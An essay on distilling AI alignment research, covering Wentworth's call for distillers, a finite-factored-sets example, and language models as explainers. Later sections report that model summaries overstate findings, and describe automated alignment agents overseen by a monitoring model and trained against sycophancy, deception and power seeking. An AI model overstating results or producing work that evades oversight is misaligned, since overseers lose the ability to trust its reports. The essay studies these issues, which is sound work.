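An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what the researchers are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders follow the work. A good example from the distiller may also speed up the research. Mark Xu had done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu was preparing to do his own research and expected many others to take the same path. He thought those who stayed in distillation, though,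 would become better at it.

An adjunct saves a larger share of a researcher's time when the research is short relative to the writing. If a result takes ten months to work out and two to write up, a researcher who handed over all of the writing would finish six results in the time that five take now. If the result takes only two months to work out, the researcher would finish twice as many. The real gain would be smaller, because the researcher would still have to answer the adjunct's questions and check the draft.

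According to Wentworth, the scarce skills are inventing examples while reading or discussing mathematics, extracting the intuitive story from an argument, and writing or drawing it clearly. He also wanted distillers to do most of the work, so that researchers need little effort to explain things to them and readers need little effort to understand the result. In the earlier formula, *a* + *bN*, a distiller takes over part of the author's *a* and lowers each reader's *b*. An adjunct has to write decent things quickly, without too much perfectionism, and Distill's editors had never managed to do that.

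Getting started seemed easy for an independent distiller, who could explain some existing research and use the results in a grant application. Wentworth named two possible funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, but the second collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. An aspiring adjunct first had to find a willing researcher, and Wentworth advised simply asking. He also listed which of his own ideas most needed distilling, but offered no bounties because he didn't want the administrative work.

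### Courses, jobs and websites

Several projects followed within months, including the student contest in which entrants explained alignment papers. Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall, who later developed the ARENA course, set up a six-week practicum, which they described in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022). They had started planning it around the time of Wentworth's post, and he told them to rebuild it from scratch. For the trial run in September 2022, they wanted three to five groups of three or four people, each group with a facilitator. Participants needed to know the basics of alignment already.

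In the first two weeks, each participant would form a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful and which techniques might achieve it. They would then spend three weeks understanding a piece of research and writing their own distillation, with comments from the group. In the last week they would review how it had gone and revise their hypothesis. Hallgren and McDougall compared this loop to the scientific method, and admitted that they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. But the outline didn't include a test on outside readers, so participants couldn't easily tell whether their hypotheses were right. One applicant, who called distillation a "Plan B" in case research engineering didn't work out, found the syllabus too theoretical at the start and suggested that people write something short in the first week.

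MATS, a training program then called SERI MATS, included a distillation workshop led by Wentworth. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, was hiring research staff who would do some distillation.

The job closest to Wentworth's adjunct role was for infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. Its developers advertised for someone to help them communicate it. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought the theory might be relevant to his work, but he had given up on the posts explaining it. He inferred from the job advertisement that many others had too.

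Rob Miles started AISafety.info, a website of short answers to questions about AI risk. A member of the team listed subjects that still needed articles, including the agendas of alignment groups, AI policy proposals, forecasts, and what the most powerful models were doing. An article on the most powerful models goes out of date within months, whereas an explanation of a theorem can remain useful for decades, so a site like this needs permanent staff or volunteers to keep its articles current.

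MATS and AISafety.info both appear to be still running in 2026, but MATS mainly trains researchers, and distillation was only ever a small part of it. AISafety.info serves a wider public than the researchers Wentworth wanted to help. The practicum does not seem to have become a regular course.

### A worked example: finite factored sets

"Finite Factored Sets in Pictures", which Magdalena Wache published in December 2022, came out of Wentworth's workshop. It explains a theory that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant introduced in May 2021, partly to describe agents without taking "belief" or "agency" as a starting point. The podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021) uses chess to illustrate the difficulty. A player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, which in turn depends on the move. Garrabrant's theory starts with the simpler problem of telling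 which properties of a situation come before which others.

Take a set of four things: a blue square, a blue circle, an orange square and an orange circle. A partition sorts the set into groups that don't overlap, so it amounts to a property. Color is one partition and shape is another. A factorization is a collection of partitions that work together like coordinates, and it has to meet two conditions:

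- Every combination of properties picks out exactly one element. "Blue" and "circle" together pick out the blue circle and nothing else.
- No partition puts everything into a single group. This is like leaving out 1 when factoring a whole number.

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. Color and shape factor the four-element set, much as 2 × 2 factors 4. If an orange triangle replaced the orange circle, color and shape would no longer factor the set, because it would have no blue triangle.

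The four elements can also be split in a less obvious way, with the blue square and orange circle in one group and the blue circle and orange square in the other. Any two of these three splits make a factorization. The partition that puts every element in its own group is also a factorization by itself, so there are four in total.

The less obvious split matters in Wache's main example. Someone records two bits, *X* and *Y*, many times. *Z* is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

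| | *Y* = 0 | *Y* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *X* = 0 | 1% (bits match, *Z* = 0) | 9% (bits differ, *Z* = 1) |
| *X* = 1 | 81% (bits differ, *Z* = 1) | 9% (bits match, *Z* = 0) |

*X* and *Y* are related, but with the usual approach, Judea Pearl's causal graphs, you can't tell from these two variables whether *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*, or something else causes both. But *X* and *Z* are independent. Each is 0 in 10% of cases, and both are 0 in 1%, which is 10% of 10%. So *X* and *Z* can serve as the factors.

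The history of a property is the smallest set of factors someone has to know to work it out. The history of *X* is just *X*. The history of *Y* contains both *X* and *Z*, because *Y* is 1 exactly when they differ. In Garrabrant's theory, one property comes before another if its history is only part of the other's, so *X* comes before *Y*. Wache concludes that *X* causes *Y*. Garrabrant's central theorem is, roughly, that two properties are independent exactly when their histories have no factor in common.

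Wache draws the elements as colored shapes and the partitions as rings around them, and she asks readers to find a history before showing them the answer. Readers can see at a glance that there is no orange star, instead of checking a list of intersections written in symbols. A LessWrong moderator who featured the post liked the exercises and began to imagine a factored set as a box with one dimension per factor. The moderator found the pictures less helpful towards the end, where Wache explains how to infer causes.

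Readers also tested that part hardest. One wrote a short program that chooses *Y* first, uses it to set *X*, and produces the same four probabilities. Wache replied that this works only by coincidence. In the program, *X* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whenever *Y* is 1. If the chance of a 1 were 60% instead, *X* and *Z* would each still be 0 about a tenth of the time, but they would no longer be exactly independent. When *X* and *Z* are the causes of *Y*, they stay independent however they affect it. Garrabrant's method therefore treats exact independence as a sign of the causal structure.

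Another reader wasn't satisfied, because *Z* is built out of *X* and *Y*, and the standard theorems that rule out such coincidences don't obviously cover that case. Wache agreed that the conditions of one of these theorems weren't met. A third reader found a gap in her argument about hidden causes. A fire may explain both smoke coming from a house and screams inside it, but nobody can deduce the fire from them with certainty. Her argument had assumed that such deductions were possible, and she rewrote it.

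It is harder to establish whether later research built on the post. Thomas Kehrenberg had noted in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (2022) that there was little secondary literature on the theory, so Wache's post filled a gap. On LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page, her post had 174 points and Garrabrant's introduction had 148. On the Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* page, where the votes come from a smaller group of researchers, hers had 49 and his 54. These votes show that people valued the explanation, perhaps non-specialists most of all.

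The same Alignment Forum page lists a reformulation of the theory by Matthias G. Mayer, but nothing on the page connects his work to the pictures, and he could have worked directly from Garrabrant's papers. Wache wrote that she hadn't looked closely at uses of the theory in alignment. She later co-authored *The Local Interaction Basis*, an interpretability paper, which fits Wentworth's expectation that many distillers would go on to do research.

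### Is distillation a separate job?

One commenter on Wentworth's post disliked the idea of making distillation a separate role. He had spent most of the previous five months explaining his own field, and he pointed out that researchers and distillers both start out confused and gradually become less so. Someone trying to explain a paper may also discover that it is wrong, which is original research. He wanted grantmakers to reward good teaching even if it is unoriginal, but he also wanted active researchers to consider pausing to explain their work. He thought he had learned more from writing his explanations than anyone would from reading them.

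A second commenter thought the idea of a distiller came from treating alignment as a branch of mathematics, where a theorem can be correct but badly written up. Much of alignment research is closer to a long argument in which people clarify and retract claims, and it is hard to say which part of that work a distiller would do.

In reply, another commenter wrote that plenty of people want to do alignment research but wouldn't be very effective at it, and that many of them might do more good as distillers. This is a practical argument for the role even if distillation and research overlap, but it depends on explaining being easier than research. Hazell (2022), in *Another call for EA distillers*, extended Wentworth's proposal to the whole effective altruism movement, and a commenter called grant raised this problem there, arguing that the two jobs need very similar skills, so most people who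 could become good distillers become researchers instead, for reasons such as status and impact. Another commenter, PabloAMC, agreed but added that researchers often need to live near a research group, whereas distillers can work from anywhere. Hazell replied that the skills overlap only partly, since many great academics struggle to simplify their main ideas.

Wache's post supports both sides. She explained a theory she hadn't invented, and thousands of words of comments show how much readers valued it. But to defend the explanation she had to find out which assumptions the causal inference needed, which was close to research. An adjunct unable to join that discussion would have had to keep consulting Garrabrant.

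A mathematician who works in two branches of geometry had a different worry, that alignment researchers who relied on distillers to explain their work might skip the writing that would have exposed their own mistakes. Authors in one of his branches are expected to explain themselves fully, while poor and incomplete explanations are normal in the other. The second branch can move faster for a while, but it accumulates gaps in its foundations, and researchers sometimes miss a critical point because nobody wrote out the details. He was mainly criticizing a lack of rigor, though he thought it often goes together with poor explanation.

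### The word, and the risk of seeming to copy

Some people objected to the term "distillation" because in chemistry it means concentrating a liquid, while a reader stuck on a dense proof needs more words, examples and diagrams. One commenter preferred "pedagogy", and noted that Miles doesn't try to fit as many insights as possible into each second of video. Others replied that "pedagogy" also covers things like how long a lecture should last, and that a distiller does remove jargon.

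The choice of word may have influenced what people wrote. According to *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations*, Wentworth came to think that a growing number of distillations merely repeated the original or cut it down to its conclusions, and that a good one should often be longer than its source. Hazell wanted shorter texts, such as one- or two-page summaries of new papers for people who couldn't keep up. Both forms are useful, but they help with different kinds of research debt. A summary reduces noise by helping people decide what to read, but it does little for someone who has already chosen a paper and can't understand it.

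The practicum's curriculum broadened the meaning of distillation further to include mapping a field and translating ideas between research programs. This confused one reader, who had understood the term to mean making a single existing piece of work clearer or more concise.

A commenter with an interest in the biology of aging warned that distillers could get a reputation for plagiarism. He had rewritten a chapter of an academic handbook in livelier language for his blog, crediting its author with the ideas and structure. When he described this on a Reddit forum for academics, several people called it stealing, and some said he was unfit to be a graduate student. He advised people to be extremely careful, to ask the original author first, and perhaps not to publish at all.

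Another commenter doubted this would happen often, since academics generally like it when people try to understand their work, and a sentence at the top linking to the original should be enough. The Reddit thread is also weak evidence, because the first version of the question said he would "publish" the essay, which many people took to mean passing it off as his own in a journal. The danger is probably small in alignment, since Wentworth was asking people to rewrite his posts and Garrabrant gave Wache feedback on hers. A student who hopes for a university job has more reason to worry, and should at least ask the author.

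### Many distillations, few distillers

The quality of the results turned out to be a bigger problem. *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, a LessWrong post from May 2022, predicted this soon after the call. It distinguishes four strategies: encouraging people, paying them, mentoring them, and studying explanation scientifically. Encouragement and money would be enough if plenty of people already knew how to explain things well. But the post argues that almost nobody does so reliably and that the skill is hard to learn alone, so those two strategies would mostly produce mediocre explanations. Mentoring is more realistic, but it doesn't scale well and the mentors' knowledge stays within a small circle. The post compares explanation to writing mathematical proofs, which bright school students do badly until they take a course, and no equivalent course exists for explanation.

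Wentworth agreed with this criticism. He said his call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but that it did not address the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful about funding, because funders can identify great explainers fairly easily. The work is public, and even a non-expert can judge much of it. The main risk is that readers only think they have understood, which they can check by trying to use what they learned. Another commenter on his original post suggested sitting with a reader from the intended audience and asking them to think aloud, which would take a distiller perhaps an hour.

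A later LessWrong review of *Call For Distillers* said that some distillations had been great, but the reviewer found many of them "kinda meh" and now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer thought it was natural and reasonable for people to write distillations while learning a subject. But most learners aren't skilled yet, and as they published more, good distillations became harder to find.

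The reviewer didn't think this refuted Wentworth, who had called for distillers rather than distillations. Contests and the exercises at MATS produced distillations but didn't automatically produce people who kept at it long enough to become good. The reviewer was also unsure how much of the wave Wentworth had caused, because the community seemed ready for it anyway. The reviewer's view of the posts' quality is one person's impression, without a count of good and bad posts, but it matches what Wentworth said about regurgitated papers. Another researcher likewise wrote that most distillations he had seen, including many of his own, were useful as learning exercises but useless to most other people.

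In 2017, Olah and Carter had recommended hiring people for several years. Most of the efforts that followed the 2022 call lasted only weeks or months.

### Is progress limited by reasoning or by sharing?

All of this matters only if better explanations would speed up alignment research. Progress might instead be limited by how well people, or AI systems, can reason about the problems.

Those who blame poor sharing don't have to claim that somebody has already solved alignment. They can say that pieces of a solution are spread among people who can't follow each other's work. Wentworth's result was unavailable to everyone else for two months, and the reader who gave up on infra-Bayesianism may have been missing exactly the tool he needed. One supporter of distillation imagined a problem about detecting changes inside a neural network that looks intractable until someone restates it in terms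 that infra-Bayesian mathematics can handle. There is also a real case of scattered knowledge. A commenter called *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, one of the most valuable distillations in alignment, because many people in the field already used its ideas before anyone had set them out together. (A newcomer replied that he had found every sentence of it heavy going, so one field may need several distillations of the same ideas.)

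The case for reasoning starts from the fact that a solution has to be found before anyone can explain it. If the missing step is an idea nobody has had, a clear account of the problem helps more people understand it but doesn't solve it. Anyone who knows school algebra can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, but it stayed unproven for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with methods that didn't exist in Fermat's time.

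The two views lead to different expectations.

| | If sharing is the limit | If reasoning is the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A well-explained open problem | Someone with the right tools solves it fairly soon | It stays open although many people understand it |
| A much clearer account of an existing theory | New results that use the theory | More readers but few new results |
| Stronger reasoners with the same literature | A modest gain | Rapid progress |

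In some alignment work, clear explanations were not enough to solve the open problems. Olah and his colleagues explained superposition clearly in 2020, but five years later researchers had better tools for it and no full solution. Wache's post made factored sets much easier to learn, but no burst of new work on them is visible. Garrabrant had described several open questions about the theory, including whether a computer could always decide if one property must come before another. A reader can understand that question from Wache's pictures without knowing how to answer it.

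But these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. People may have left factored sets alone because they doubted the theory would help with alignment, not because the reasoning or explanation was lacking. Sharing partly worked for superposition, since the clear statement of the problem helped people develop sparse autoencoders. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 don't settle the question either. These systems were trained on far more of the literature than any person has read, so part of their success may come from combining results that no single person knew.

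Alignment also differs from Fermat's Last Theorem because its researchers often disagree about what would count as a solution. Much of the work is turning vague worries into precise questions, and in that work explaining is hard to separate from reasoning. This is probably where distillation can help most, and where an unskilled distiller can do the most harm by making an open question look settled.

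The period after 2022 was a poor test of the sharing view. If most distillations were mediocre, alignment researchers never found out what a large supply of good ones would do. Any list of well-explained but unsolved problems is also biased, because it leaves out problems that were solved soon after they were explained well. For a fairer test, researchers could start with a fixed list of open problems, such as the 200 that Neel Nanda published for interpretability, and record when each one first got a good explanation. They could then compare how often problems were solved in the three years after a good explanation with how often similar problems were solved that did not yet have one.

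## Language models as explainers

Good distillers remained scarce after 2022, and language models seemed an obvious way to make up the shortage. In March 2022, a month before Wentworth's call, a team from AI Safety Camp, which helps people start alignment research, had asked researchers what software they wanted. In *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*, the team announced plans to build a suite of tools.

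### What researchers asked for

*Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, December 2022) reported 22 responses. Respondents complained that they had too many papers to read and that understanding and writing took too long. One said that infra-Bayesianism was scary. Another got little out of other people's writing and wanted someone to sit down and explain everything.

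The team told respondents to assume that the proposed tools would work. Many strongly agreed that a simulated version of their favorite alignment researcher, commenting on their drafts, would make them more productive. They also saw value in summaries, and someone suggested attaching a chatbot to each paper to answer questions about it. But one respondent worried that a writing assistant would lead to more undigested thoughts and make good posts harder to find. The survey is too small to show what the field wanted, and some of its findings are GPT-3's summaries of the open-ended answers.

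In her 2025 essay for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale proposes "cognitive compilers", tools that translate technical research into more accessible forms, much as a compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. She argues that the right translation depends on the reader's purpose. A learner needs an explanation at their level, while someone checking a result needs a correct, formal statement.

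Her only example of a cognitive compiler is Distill, and she doesn't mention language models. But a model can write a different version for every reader, which Distill's editors could never have done. The comparison with a compiler also sets a high standard. Programmers rarely check a compiler's output because they can rely on it to preserve what the program does, whereas a language model may change the meaning of what it explains.

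### The cost of checking

Olah and Carter's formula, *a* + *bN*, has no term for checking whether an explanation is right. If each reader spends *c* hours on that, the total becomes

*a* + (*b* + *c*)*N*.

This example extends the 2017 formula to language models, again with invented hours. In the earlier example, an author wrote a rough paper in 10 hours and could spend another 100 making it clear, which would cut each reader's time from five hours to four. In this one, a model turns the rough paper into an equally clear explanation in almost no time.

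| Readers | Rough paper | Careful author | Model, no checking | Model, *c* = ½ hour | Model, *c* = 1 hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 110 hours | 190 hours | 90 hours | 100 hours | 110 hours |
| 200 | 1,010 hours | 910 hours | 810 hours | 910 hours | 1,010 hours |
| 1,000 | 5,010 hours | 4,110 hours | 4,010 hours | 4,510 hours | 5,010 hours |

If each reader has to spend an hour checking the model's explanation, it saves no time, however many readers there are. If checking takes half an hour, the model saves more time overall than a careful author only when a paper has fewer than 200 readers. Models are therefore most useful for the many papers with small audiences, which nobody would otherwise spend 100 hours explaining.

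One expert could also check and correct the model's explanation for all readers. If this takes 20 hours, the total is 30 + 4*N* hours, or 830 hours for 200 readers. The expert's work saves time overall from 20 readers upwards, compared with 100 for the careful author. A distiller would then be more of an editor than a writer. However, the main advantage of a chatbot over an article is that it can answer readers' questions, and the expert can't check those answers in advance. Each reader has to check them alone, and newcomers are usually the least able to do so.

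Many readers will skip the check, but they can still lose time to errors they miss. If one explanation in four contains an error that later wastes four hours of a reader's time, readers lose an hour each on average, which again cancels the time saved.

### Summaries that claim too much

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied a common error in which a summary makes a broader claim than the original. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

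They looked for summaries that dropped the limits on who or what a result applied to, turned a past-tense finding about one sample into a present-tense statement, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one example, researchers had reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, without mentioning the doses, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

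The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. For the second column, the models were asked only for a summary. For the third, they were also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
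| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the main exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that companies may train models on ratings from people who prefer confident, widely applicable answers. They found no significant difference between the Claude models and the original texts, so they recommend Claude. But the difference for Claude 3.7 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.064), and its rate in the table is twice that of the originals.

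Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model tested with and without the request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so readers couldn't check less just because they had told the model to be careful. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the minimum, than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

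People exaggerate findings too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as for the experts. These experts write for other doctors, though, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

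The figures don't transfer directly to machine learning or mathematics. A present-tense claim about a drug may go beyond the evidence, but authors normally state a theorem in the present tense. The closest equivalent would be leaving out one of the theorem's conditions. All ten models are also old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The study does show that a generally more capable model can be a less faithful summarizer, so users can't assume that later releases fixed the problem.

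Peters and Chin-Yee tested models' wording but did not measure how much readers learned. A model might get a few details wrong and still teach people more than a dense paper they would have abandoned. Researchers could test this by comparing how much newcomers learn from reading the paper, reading a model's explanation or questioning a model, counting the time spent checking as well as reading.

### Can models find the better idea?

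The best distillation changes the ideas themselves, as Chow's guide to forcing did. A model that only shortens or rephrases a paper does the easier part of the job. Changing the ideas is harder and closer to research, and two studies of AI agents doing alignment research give some indirect evidence about it.

In the first, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23% of the gap. The copies of Claude closed 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

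Some of their successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which closed 75% of the gap, rates each training example partly by whether the strong model represents similar examples close together and whether the weak model gave those neighbors the same label, then trains on the higher-rated half. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but an expert can follow it in a few lines of pseudocode. Another method, which closed 68%, can be explained in a sentence: it trains first on the examples the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

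So models can find ideas that experts hadn't thought promising, but in the second study they mostly stayed close to the literature. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. For sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. For deception, the agents' best method and the best human proposal used the same core mechanism.

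When the researchers required the agents' methods to be sufficiently novel, as judged by another model, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human proposals scored 36 and 41, respectively. In a separate test, in which another model tried to provoke the bad behavior in conversation, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

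Neither study tested whether a new idea made anything easier to understand. The agents were optimizing for a higher score, and Wen and colleagues point out that an elegant method may score lower than a crude one. A more direct test would give a model an open exposition problem, such as forcing, and see whether students find its explanation natural. The model would also need a way to tell whether it had succeeded, and no benchmark measures how good a choice of notation is.

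The second study has one encouraging result about ordinary distillation. Before the agents started, four other agents read the literature and wrote a short guide to each method, with the key insight, the conditions under which it helps, and a recipe for reproducing it. With these guides, the agents in the sycophancy experiment closed 29.4% of the safety gap, which is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. When Chen and colleagues removed the guides, that share fell to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. This suggests that the guides helped the agents more than being able to search for the original papers. But each condition was run only once, and the readers who benefited were other models.

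### More methods than anyone will read

The same agents also produce research debt. In the main experiments, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each kind of bad behavior, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,601 methods in all, "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them".

They therefore made the agents write a "mini-paper" about each method before training. It had to explain why the method should work, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the data and the training procedure. A monitoring model compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two didn't match or if the mini-paper left out something needed to reproduce the method. The agents couldn't change the mini-paper after seeing the result, so they couldn't invent a better explanation later.

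This is more documentation than many human researchers provide, but reading it still takes time. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the graphics processor, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960 and might produce 150 methods. If a researcher spent an hour on each mini-paper, reading them all would take almost four working weeks and cost $22,500.

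Nobody has to read all the papers. A leaderboard ranks the methods, and most of the sycophancy papers are variations on one technique, so one good explanation could cover nearly all of them. Records of the failed attempts may even reduce research debt. Human researchers seldom publish what didn't work, and Wen and colleagues hope the agents' complete records will save others from repeating the same failures.

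In the workflow Anthropic describes, Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. To do that, people have to understand the winning methods, and the mini-paper only partly helps. It explains why an agent expected the method to work, but an agent wrote it before anyone knew whether the method worked, and a method can succeed for a different reason. The monitor checks whether a reader could reproduce the method, which is easier than checking whether the reader would understand it.

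Some of the methods may also be needlessly complicated. Another model rated the complexity of each mini-paper, and the ratings rose during the runs for all ten kinds of bad behavior. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. A distiller might therefore be able to remove parts of a winning method without losing much. In the earlier study, complexity leveled off while the scores kept improving.

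Human readers also need to check what the scores leave out. Chen and colleagues' winning methods had to pass a test of general ability that could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The paper's abstract says the methods "largely" preserve general capability. Anthropic's announcement says they worked "without degrading capabilities", which is the kind of broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee found in model-written summaries. Readers of the announcement alone have no reason to suspect a drop, and the details are in an appendix.

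Wen and colleagues wrote that they could still understand the agents' ideas, and that understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. The researchers are specialists who had worked on the same problem, so *b* and *c* were probably as low for them as for anyone. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are harder to understand, and they suggest also training agents to be legible. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that evaluating research could replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck.

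People may soon be tempted to use methods before anyone has digested them. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A company under pressure could adopt such a method for its score and leave the explanation for later, much as a software team ships code it plans to rewrite.

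All of these agents worked on problems where results can largely be checked with a numerical score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, is about research without such a score. They argue that alignment includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar point about conceptual work, where people evaluate arguments mainly by thinking about them.

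Much of the writing that Wentworth wanted distillers to explain is of this kind. A proof checker can confirm a theorem whose proof nobody understands, but it can't check whether a definition of abstraction captures what matters. For that research, *c* may be almost as large as the effort of working through the original, and a fluent explanation with a subtle mistake could be worse than none.
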